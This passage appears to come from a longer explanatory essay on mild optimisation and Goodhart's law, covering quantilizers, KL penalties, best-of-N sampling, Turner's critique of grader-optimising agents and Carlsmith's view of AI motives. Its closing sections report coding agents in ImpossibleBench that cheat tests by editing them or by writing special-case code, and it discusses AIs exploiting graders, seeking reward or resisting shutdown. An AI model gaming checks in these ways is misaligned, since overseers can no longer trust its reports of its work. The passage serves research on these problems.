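In 2015 Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, proposed the *quantilizer*. It starts from a reference policy, such as a list of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, and a fraction q. It then chooses in three steps:

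1. It ranks the actions by their expected score on the proxy.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities under the reference policy add up to q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the reference policy.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the best tenth of what a person might do. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person might take.

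*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents, compares search to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. Suppose the heap holds 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks the best. Someone who always takes the best-looking apple will get the rotten one every time, but picking at random from the 100 best-looking apples carries only a 1 in 100 chance of getting it.

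The general guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Step 3 divides the probability of each kept action by q, and step 2 reduces that of each discarded action to zero. An action on the borderline may be partly kept. For every action, then:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, provided that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

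expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P

With q = 0.01, if the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million runs, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster is. The quantilizer also never takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

A trading example shows what the designer gets in return. Suppose people's trading plans earn £10 on average, and the best 1 per cent earn about £150. One plan in a million crashes a small market. It earns £10,000, the highest profit, but costs other traders £500,000, a loss the proxy doesn't measure.

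| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | £10 | £0.50 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.01) | 1 in 10,000 | £151 | £50 |
| Maximiser | Certain | £10,000 | £500,000 |

After subtracting the hidden cost, the quantilizer gains about £101 on average, compared with £9.50 for the imitator. If the crash cost other traders £2 million instead, the quantilizer would lose £49 on average, while the imitator would still gain £8. If q were one in a million, the quantilizer would cause a crash every time.

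### The sense in which a quantilizer is best

Suppose a designer will not let any action become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by raising the best action to its maximum allowed probability, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, calls this optimal among the strategies that keep expected harm low in this sense.

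The designer also has a reason to insist on the limit. If they know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under the reference policy, any single action might account for all of it. A strategy that makes that action 1,000 times as likely could then have an expected cost of 1,000k. The quantilizer's guaranteed result is its expected score minus k/q, and for a suitable q no other strategy can guarantee more.

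This reasoning fails if the proxy can leave out benefits as well as costs. Suppose a person chooses equally often between two actions, one with a hidden loss of £1 million and the other with a hidden gain of £1 million. The hidden value averages zero, so the reference policy looks harmless. If the proxy slightly prefers the first action, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses £1 million each time. This can't happen when hidden values are never positive, because an average of zero then means that none of the person's actions has a hidden cost.

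Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how far the assumption can be relaxed. If no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, the guarantee becomes:

expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

In the trading example, allowing hidden benefits of just £1 reduces the quantilizer's guarantee from £101 to about £2, while the imitator's stays at £9.50. Carey proves that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either pure imitation or pure optimisation always has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. The case for quantilizing is therefore strongest for narrow tasks in which people would already have noticed most of what makes an action good, and either written it down or demonstrated it. It is much weaker for actions with far-reaching consequences, since some of those consequences will be unexpectedly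 good.

### KL penalties and best-of-N

Developers of language models already limit optimisation in two related ways. When they train a model by reinforcement learning to produce replies that a reward model scores highly, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original to the new policy's behaviour. The best possible policy has a simple form:

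new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

A small β allows strong optimisation. If one reply scores one point more than another, optimisation multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

The quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while the KL penalty limits only an average across actions, so it can let a single very high-scoring action become enormously more likely. In the trading example, halving the penalty's β from £1,000 to £500 raises the chance of a crash from about 2 per cent to 99.8 per cent, because the crash earns far more than any other plan and the exponential magnifies the difference. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, no action can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely, and the quantilizer's proof applies with that factor in place of 1/q.

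*Best-of-N sampling* needs no further training. The system draws N replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. A reply can win only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most N times its reference probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer does slightly better within that limit, because its choice ranks on average at the 99.5th percentile of the reference policy, while the best-of-100 winner ranks at about the 99th.

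If no two replies have the same score, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference policy is:

log N − (N − 1)/N

The winner's percentile u, as a fraction between 0 and 1, has density N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives the formula. For N = 100, the formula gives 3.6 in natural-log units. Doubling N adds about 0.7, so best-of-N moves away from the reference policy slowly as N grows.

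| Method | Most that an action's probability can grow | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q times | log(1/q) |
| KL penalty | exp(reward range/β) times | Depends on the rewards |
| Best-of-N | N times | At most log N − (N − 1)/N |

The best-of-N formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence when replies can tie or repeat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the divergence levels off if the set of outputs is finite and the reference policy sometimes produces the highest-scoring one. If the reference policy produces that output 1 per cent of the time, the divergence can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6, however large N becomes.

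Best-of-N also suggests a practical way to build a quantilizer. A comment on *Explained Simply*, a forum post about quantilizers, proposes training a language model that its makers believe is safe, then sampling from it to estimate the cutoff score for the top fraction q of outputs. The system then keeps sampling until an output beats that score. Each action takes about 100 samples when q is 0.01, and about a million when q is one in a million.

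### How much pressure is too much

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can respond to increasing pressure on a proxy. It can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. If it improves and then declines, the turning point is called the *hacking threshold*, and a designer would like to stop there. The paper proposes drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution instead of using a fixed N. This closely approximates the KL-penalised policy without retraining the model, and lets a designer adjust the pressure smoothly by changing the distribution's average.

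For some proxies, no amount of optimisation pressure improves the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows this with exact calculations on a small set of outputs with known rewards. The reference policy earns a true reward of 0.3085. With one proxy, increasing the pressure first raises the true reward to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398 at the strongest setting. With another, the true reward falls from the start because the proxy favours a bad output that is already easy to reach. Even a method that could only adjust how it conditioned the outputs got a true reward of about 0.042 while scoring 0.870 on this proxy.

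This is consistent with the quantilizer's guarantee, which allows the expected hidden harm to grow by a factor of up to 1/q. When the reference policy often does what the proxy wrongly rewards, that factor is enough to do serious damage. Mild optimisation therefore protects best against mistakes that are rare in familiar behaviour.

A related problem occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a scoring system that picks the highest-scoring of N candidate movements. As N grows, the system increasingly picks movements whose predicted scores are too high. The paper also examines *soft best-of-N*, in which the system picks at random but favours candidates with higher scores, so that a single overestimated score no longer decides the choice.

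A designer can also correct the scores before selecting. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique that rewards exploring agents for finding unfamiliar things. A network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and its errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. The paper subtracts a penalty based on these errors, so an unfamiliar reply needs a higher original score to be selected. It proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-N in some simple models, but cautions that these aren't realistic descriptions of language or reward models.

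### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks modified from standard tests for learning algorithms. People demonstrated each task. Carey then ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a network to imitate those in the top fraction q. He compared these quantilizers with a network trained on all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

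| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True aim | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each moment | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

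On all three tasks, the maximiser scored well on the proxy but badly on the true aim, where the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where the one with q = 0.01 did clearly better than the imitator and those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than the imitator.

These results don't follow the theory closely. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball meets the condition for Carey's guarantee, because its hidden value is a penalty that can never become a bonus. One difference is that people who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to perform better, so selecting for the proxy selected better demonstrations. The amount of data may matter too, since the best 1 per cent of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.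 The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on four examples may approximate one poorly.

The experiments used three small tasks and five training runs for each method, so they are much better evidence against maximising a bad proxy than for choosing quantilizing over imitation. They also predate current language models, whose developers can draw new samples from a reference policy instead of relying on a fixed set of demonstrations.

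### Setting the pressure by how reliable the goal is

Designers usually can't use Taylor's bound to choose q, because they don't know the hidden cost or how much of it would be acceptable. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes calculating how hard the agent should optimise from how reliable its proxy is. In his scheme, the agent has a probability distribution over what its designers might value. It also has a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on how badly this distribution predicts their true values, on average, across familiar behaviour. Engineers can get such a limit by testing the distribution on examples held back from training.

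The argument then applies the quantilizer's proof to prediction error instead of hidden cost. If the error averages at most B on familiar behaviour and can't be negative, it averages at most B/q under the new policy. (Gillen's measure of error can be negative, so he first adds a constant.) The agent considers every set of values that fits this limit and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. B is smaller when the proxy is more reliable, so the agent can optimise harder and move further from familiar behaviour.

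If the designer knows the average distance between the proxy and the true values, the best policy is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's measure of error, the best policy is sometimes not a quantilizer, because it also avoids the very highest-scoring plans when their scores are too uncertain. His examples are small simulations with an invented bound on the error that is more than ten times its actual size. That margin was realistic for its time. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the theoretical bound on error was about 16 per cent, while the estimated error was 1.8 per cent. Such a loose bound would make the agent much more cautious than it needs to be.

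Gillen's method also requires the agent to compare whole policies at once, and he left open how to approximate this quickly for a language model. A reader added that designers would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation, since each increase brings a gain and little visible harm. Gillen agreed that the temptation remains, but hoped people would be less inclined to change a setting that came from a calculation.

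Later that year, Gillen and colleagues asked whether an agent with good enough beliefs would need any limit. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. An agent that knows this will expect a plan with a score of 4 to be worth only 2. It still picks the plan with the highest score, but the score doesn't mislead it. If some plans have much noisier scores than others, and the agent can't tell which, an extreme score may be mostly error. The agent will then prefer a plan with a moderate score because it expects that plan to be worth more. The *AISC team report* on this work concludes that an agent with correct beliefs should maximise expected value, and that doing so avoids Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allows.

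The difficulty returns when the beliefs are themselves estimates. An agent that underestimates its errors on some class of plans will overvalue those plans, and if it maximises, it will favour them. Adding beliefs about how wrong the first beliefs might be doesn't solve this, because the added beliefs can be mistaken too. Soft optimisation therefore hedges against beliefs that are wrong in ways the agent can't represent. The team left experiments comparing it with ordinary maximisation for future work. Gillen has since written that most of his work from before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

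### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

In *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues argue for giving up maximisation altogether. They question the usual assumption that a powerful system would behave well if it maximised the right objective function. They instead give their agents an *aspiration*, which is a target or an acceptable range for an expected result. For the cauldron, the aspiration could be an expected four buckets of water, so a plan expected to deliver 4,000 buckets would fail, as would a plan expected to deliver none.

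An agent can meet a target of four buckets on average by mixing actions. If one action is expected to deliver three buckets and another six, the agent can take the three-bucket action two thirds of the time and the six-bucket action one third of the time. It then sets a new target for each situation that might follow, so that the targets still average out to the original one. The agent only needs to find options on either side of the target, so it never has to search for the best plan.

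An agent can meet a target for its average result in many ways. It could also average four buckets by delivering 4,000 once in every 1,000 runs and nothing in the others. Heitzig and colleagues want to use this freedom to make the agent safer. A quantilizer chooses among acceptable plans at random, but they would have the agent compare those plans by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power it would gain or how many future states it could reach. They worry that dangerous plans may not be rare enough for a random choice to be safe.

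Using safety criteria to choose a plan brings back part of the problem that mild optimisation was meant to avoid, because a criterion such as "gains little power" is also a proxy. If the agent searches hard for the plan that scores best, it may find one that scores well only because the criterion is flawed. However, the task itself no longer pushes the agent towards extremes, and the agent could apply the safety criteria mildly too. Designers would also have to approximate these criteria, since counting all the states an agent could reach is impractical in any complex environment.

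### Is a quantilizer a maximiser with a short message?

One objection is that quantilizing amounts to limiting how many bits an AI can output. Suppose plans are drawn at random from the reference policy and numbered in a long list. About one plan in every 1/q is in the top fraction q, so the first such plan usually has a number only about log2(1/q) bits long. A maximiser that could output only that many bits, give or take a few, would therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. The limit is roughly seven bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 for q at one in a million. Researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and had not found it reassuring, so on this view quantilizers shouldn't reassure them either.

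The calculation is sound, but it compares scores rather than dangers. A maximiser that picks from a fixed random list of 100 plans is doing best-of-100 sampling, and it can make a disaster at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single random draw. That limit does not apply to a maximiser that can use its seven bits in any way. It might send a short command that starts a much more powerful program, and that command would be very improbable under a reference policy based on human behaviour. The objection succeeds against a quantilizer whose reference policy favours plans with short descriptions, so the choice of reference policy is at least as important as the choice of q.

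The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve. Gillen suggests, as a very rough guide, that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 and a human reference policy would be about as capable as the best person in 1,000.

### Many small steps

The bound applies to a single choice, and most agents make many. If an agent quantilizes each action with q = 0.1, each action can become ten times as likely, and a sequence of ten actions ten billion times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a person takes each of them one time in ten. A person would cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each action separately could cause it every time, if each of the ten actions ranked highest on the proxy.

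The increase is much smaller when each step has its own separate cost and the steps don't affect one another. Each expected cost then grows at most tenfold, and so does their sum. The danger comes from harms that build up across steps, such as gradually acquiring control of something. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games.

A natural reply is to treat the whole plan as one action and quantilize once. With q = 0.1, no sequence then becomes more than ten times as likely, however long it is. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length, but Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) shows that this need not make the method impractical. In an MDP, or Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy represents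 the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in this setting. The policy can choose each action from the current state alone.

Kosoy's result covers environments with finitely many states and doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and usefulness. If an agent shares a factor of ten equally among ten steps, each step can become only about 1.26 times as likely, which is like choosing from the best 79 per cent of human actions each time. Gillen suggests choosing each action of a plan in light of the earlier ones, so that the complete plan has the right overall probability. A reader replied that people rarely know how to break a set of plans into steps exactly, and that approximate methods may bring back the original problem.

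### Modest goals and stronger successors

An agent that doesn't maximise anything can still come into conflict with people. Suppose an agent wants only a few trillion paperclips. People who learned of this might switch it off, so its surest way to get them could be to prevent people from interfering. Making the agent search less hard would still leave its goal incompatible with theirs.

Defenders of quantilizers can respond that people very rarely prevent others from interfering, so a quantilizer will rarely do so either. This defence depends on the reference policy. Alex Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, for a tendency to seek power, but gives every option the same reference probability. If most of the available outcomes require an agent to keep its resources, then for most goals most of the high-scoring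 outcomes will too, and picking at random among them won't help. A reference policy that imitates people isn't uniform, so the result doesn't carry over to it directly. Heitzig's answer is that a system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's foreseeable goals, which requires it to recognise such conflicts as well as optimise mildly.

A mild optimiser might still find it easy to build a maximiser to do the work, and *Soft optimizer* regards preventing this as the central problem of mild optimisation. The satisficer in the cauldron example could accept a maximiser as its successor. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to build one, because handing over control to a maximiser would be bizarre under a suitable reference policy. But Gillen accepts that quantilizers don't always avoid this, and suggests penalising plans that gain much more power than expected.

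Staying close to familiar plans also has a drawback. *Soft optimizer* notes that if good long-term outcomes are very improbable given the current situation, a quantilizer would tend to make plans that fall short of them.

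## The case that well-built agents would not run this search

Conservative concepts, questions to a person and mild optimisation all start from an agent that ranks plans by a score. Alex Turner thinks designers should abandon that starting point. Whatever scores the plans is called the *grader*, and it may be a person, a separate model or a function inside the agent. Turner argues that an agent that looks for the plan its grader rates highest is in effect looking for the grader's mistakes.

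Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Its designers build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an *actor* that proposes plans with the sole aim of getting high grades. A plan that makes a million diamonds gets a high grade, but a plan that makes none and causes the grader to predict a billion gets a higher one. Turner concludes that the actor's goal is high predictions of diamonds rather than diamonds themselves.

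An agent can get a misleadingly high grade for a plan without tampering with any equipment. Suppose a plan's grade is the number of diamonds that a panel of brilliant people would predict after studying it for 5,000 years. The panel doesn't have to exist, because the agent can estimate its prediction. Some possible plan would probably confuse or persuade the panel into predicting an enormous number, and an agent that picks the top-rated plan will pick that one.

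### Two children

Turner explains the alternative with a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can give him one of two motives. The "evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. The "value-child" wants to work hard and behave well.

At first, both children improve. Then the evaluation-child learns more about his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they involve spending time near him. The evaluation-child starts to work a little less and visit the gym more. As he becomes more intelligent, he finds bigger flaws in her judgement, until he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard would make her rate his day at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The value-child has no reason to do any of this, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

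### Why Turner blames the design

The story illustrates the *optimiser's curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. The effect is small when there are few options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of three errors averages about 0.85 standard deviations, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2. A researcher in a bad mood who chooses among three projects may choose poorly, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

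Rare plans that fool the grader completely are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a trillion fools it. An agent that compares five plans will almost certainly not find one. But an agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans, and 100 million of them fool the grader. If the agent compares every plan, it will choose one of these unless an honest plan scores just as highly.

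A simpler goal doesn't solve the problem. Turner expects a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader for planting flowers or petting dogs as readily as one for human values, and he takes this as a sign that the design is at fault. He expects that two diamond enthusiasts, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white, would both still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but he doesn't expect that of an AI that pursues evaluations of diamonds.

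A designer might try to improve the grader along with the actor, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Christiano made a similar assumption when he suggested that a judge of burritos might need to be only modestly more capable than their maker. Turner replies that checking is no longer easier when the actor knows how the grader works and aims only for a high grade. In 2022 he was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter. These figures are his own estimates and don't come from an experiment.

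Turner allows exceptions to his claim. If a grader gives a score of 1 to one exact sequence of movements and 0 to everything else, the actor has nothing to exploit. An agent with only a few possible actions also has few ways to mislead anyone. His claim covers agents that have to find good plans their designers couldn't have written down, which is what people usually want a powerful planner to do.

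### An agent that holds the value itself

In Turner's account, the value-child plans but does very little search. On his way into school, the boy meets friends who are discussing a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through his mathematics class. This conflicts with his desire to work hard, so he looks for the cause, finds that it is the conversation, and makes an excuse to leave. He never searches for the plan he would rate as the most hard-working, and although he would rate his plan highly, that isn't why he chose it.

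Turner therefore doesn't object to scoring plans. A person who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader. Turner's warning would apply to him only if his single aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

An agent that wants diamonds also has a reason to protect its own judgement. A plan that tricks the agent into expecting diamonds is bad by the agent's own standards, because it will leave the agent with fewer diamonds. If the agent can predict the results of its own thinking, it will foresee that comparing every possible plan would turn up such tricks, so it will think more narrowly. This agent would have its own reason to keep its search limited, whereas a quantilizer's designers have to impose the limit.

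Turner accepts that such an agent could still make mistakes. One correspondent suggested that the value-child might read about the brain, decide that surgery would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that the boy would not have gone looking for a plan he was wrong about. He also accepts that one of an agent's motives may mislead another. A desire for luxury might lead the agent to see buying a gold laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, so that its desire to help people also favours the purchase.

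### What reward does in training

One reader asked how anyone would give a child the right value. Turner's answer depends on a separate claim about *reinforcement learning*, in which a training program gives a system numerical rewards and adjusts it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, and that these need not include any thought of reward, whereas textbooks often describe the trained system as maximising reward.

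Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and carrying rubbish. Later, the robot finds out how the button works. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. If the robot already wants rubbish to end up in bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

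Training does select for systems that earn reward, but it selects just as strongly for systems that pursue something that always accompanies reward. Suppose a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object it ever sees. A robot that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to touch red things would all earn the same rewards. The photographs of tanks were ambiguous in the same way. So training on reward doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, but it still could, and there is no guarantee that the robot will want what its designers intended.

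Turner limited his claim to *model-free* methods, which adjust behaviour directly in response to reward. *Model-based* systems learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan, and some explicitly search for high reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports that the writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Critics have added that a model-free method can produce a system that plans internally, and that this planning might aim at reward. If so, engineers can't tell what a system pursues just from knowing how they trained it.

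Another difficulty is that a language model has read about reward, and about fictional AIs that want it, before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas the rubbish robot acquired its goal before it knew anything about reward. Training could therefore strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it unprompted.

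He has also described a result that would prove him wrong. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, when it could either get the reward or complete the task but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Finding an unintended way to complete a task would not count.

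### Can a useful planner avoid the search?

Some readers thought Turner had avoided the hard part of the problem. Searching for good plans is useful, so people will build systems that do it, and somebody has to work out how to make those systems safe. An agent that searches less might also lose to a competitor that searches more.

Turner replied that he did not want to avoid planning. He said he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that most of the work is knowing which plans are worth considering. He also thinks exhaustive search puts an agent at a disadvantage in competition, because the agent has to defend its judgement against misleading plans that its search keeps producing.

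This reply is convincing for a person planning a trip to the shops, but less so for an AI that does as much thinking as a whole society. One critic pointed out that people already search in the limited way Turner describes and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI that matched the combined thinking of millions of people might encounter dangerous ideas as often as those millions do. If one plan in a trillion can fool an agent, an agent that considers a billion plans in its lifetime has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering one. If it considers a trillion, the chance is about 63 per cent.

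Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas, and said the example made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed. But he maintained that an agent that stumbles on them is still very different from one that seeks them out. The calculation supports him, but it also shows that the first agent's advantage shrinks as it considers more plans, unless it gets better at avoiding the dangerous ones.

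### Who decides what counts as a mistake

An agent that guards against fooling itself protects only the values it actually has. Suppose a designer trains an agent to value diamonds, but the agent's concept of a diamond includes a cheap crystal that the designer would reject. The agent fills warehouses with the crystal. Its caution about misleading plans doesn't stop it from exploiting what the designer considers a loophole, because by the agent's own standards the plan is an excellent way to make diamonds.

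Yudkowsky made much the same point to Hibbard about molecular smileys. Turner's design therefore deals with only part of the problem. The agent no longer looks for faults in someone else's judgement, but a fault in its own concept remains, and even ordinary planning may exploit it. Turner agrees that such an agent with bad values would be deadly.

The reader who raised the crystal-like problem also thought Turner's case applied only to simple graders that never change. In the reader's view, a grader could instead draw on a billion learned patterns, flag plans that seemed shady, and keep learning. Turner clarified in December 2022 that he objects to agents that pursue only or mainly the grade. On that reading, an agent may contain a sophisticated grader, as long as the agent also cares about what the grader is supposed to track.

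### How close to human must an AI's motives be?

If training is likely to give an agent a slightly different value from the intended one, the agent's safety depends on how much difference is tolerable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this depends on the kind of value. His essay, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would be catastrophic.

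Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that an AI pursuing even a slightly wrong long-term outcome as hard as it can may produce a world almost worthless to people. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject *rogue* actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

The motives that matter most here apply to actions rather than outcomes. An honest agent of this kind checks whether an action involves lying and refuses if it does, but it isn't trying to reduce the number of lies in the world. It would refuse to lie today even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later.

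To show how inaccurate such a motive can be without making an AI dangerous, Carlsmith imagines one AI with the human concept of honesty and another with a similar concept that he calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the concepts differ in a situation where it could go rogue, and the difference leads it to do so. Similarly, two honest people, Bob and Sally, probably disagree about what counts as honest in some bizarre hypothetical cases, but that isn't enough reason for someone who trusts Sally to expect Bob to lie.

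Carlsmith compares recognising a cat with making the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers work well on most new photographs, even though carefully altered images that wouldn't fool a person can fool them. Searching for the highest-scoring image demands far more of the classifier's concept of a cat. Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising cats, because the agent checks that an action is honest enough, then chooses among the acceptable actions on other grounds.

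This choice among acceptable actions can bring the original problem back. Suppose the agent's honesty check wrongly accepts one dishonest action in 1,000. The error will rarely matter if the agent considers only ten actions. But if it is trying to make as much money as possible and considers 100,000 dishonest schemes, about 100 will pass. When dishonesty is more profitable than honesty, the most profitable action that passes is likely to be one of those schemes. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem from the cauldron example, and Carlsmith treats it as one of the two biggest difficulties for his approach. His approach can't avoid it entirely, because he expects people to want some AIs that pursue goals over several years.

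The other difficulty is how much weight to give the constraint. An agent that gives honesty too little weight will lie for a large enough profit, while one that gives it too much may refuse useful work because of a tiny risk of saying something false. Carlsmith therefore doubts that absolute prohibitions would work well. He relies partly on limiting an AI's opportunities to go rogue, which he thinks is more realistic for AIs of intermediate ability than for superintelligences.

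Strange motives also make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and Carlsmith worries that an AI might behave well in tests only to win people's trust. He calls relying on superintelligences with strange drives "extremely scary", and hopes that less capable AIs can help researchers find a better method first. He is somewhat reassured that current models usually follow instructions in unfamiliar situations. Coding agents are a harder test of this, because they can try to pass the automatic checks on their work instead of following the instructions.

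### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave coding agents tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained programming problems. They then used a language model to change the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but the test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results.

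Each version contained 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench. The standard prompts included instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent found one that was wrong. Any agent that passed had broken these instructions, so the pass rate measures cheating.

GPT-5, the best of the eight models on the original tasks, cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its calls and gave a different answer the second time. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

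The wording of the prompt and the choices open to the agent made a large difference to how often it cheated. The table shows GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks before and after three changes.

| Tasks | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Stricter prompt | 92% | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Stricter prompt | 66% | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Option to stop and call for a person | 54% | 9% |

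The last result is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to pass, because an agent that wanted to pass above everything else would not choose to end its run without passing. GPT-5 seems to have treated passing the tests as part of finishing the job, and usually stopped cheating when it had another acceptable way to finish. The same option reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

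The results also show that instructions alone are a weak safeguard. GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks even under the stricter prompt. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them, but could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the output it required. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but also made the agents worse at the original, non-conflicting tasks.

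The experiment shows that agents will often violate their instructions to pass a visible test. That test is different from the reward that trained them, so whether they care about reward itself remains an open question. Impossible tasks are also unusual, so these figures don't measure how often the same agents cheat when an honest solution exists.

### A score that depended on how testers treated cheating

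A newer model cheated on tasks that did have honest solutions. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a task's length is how long a person would need to do it, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

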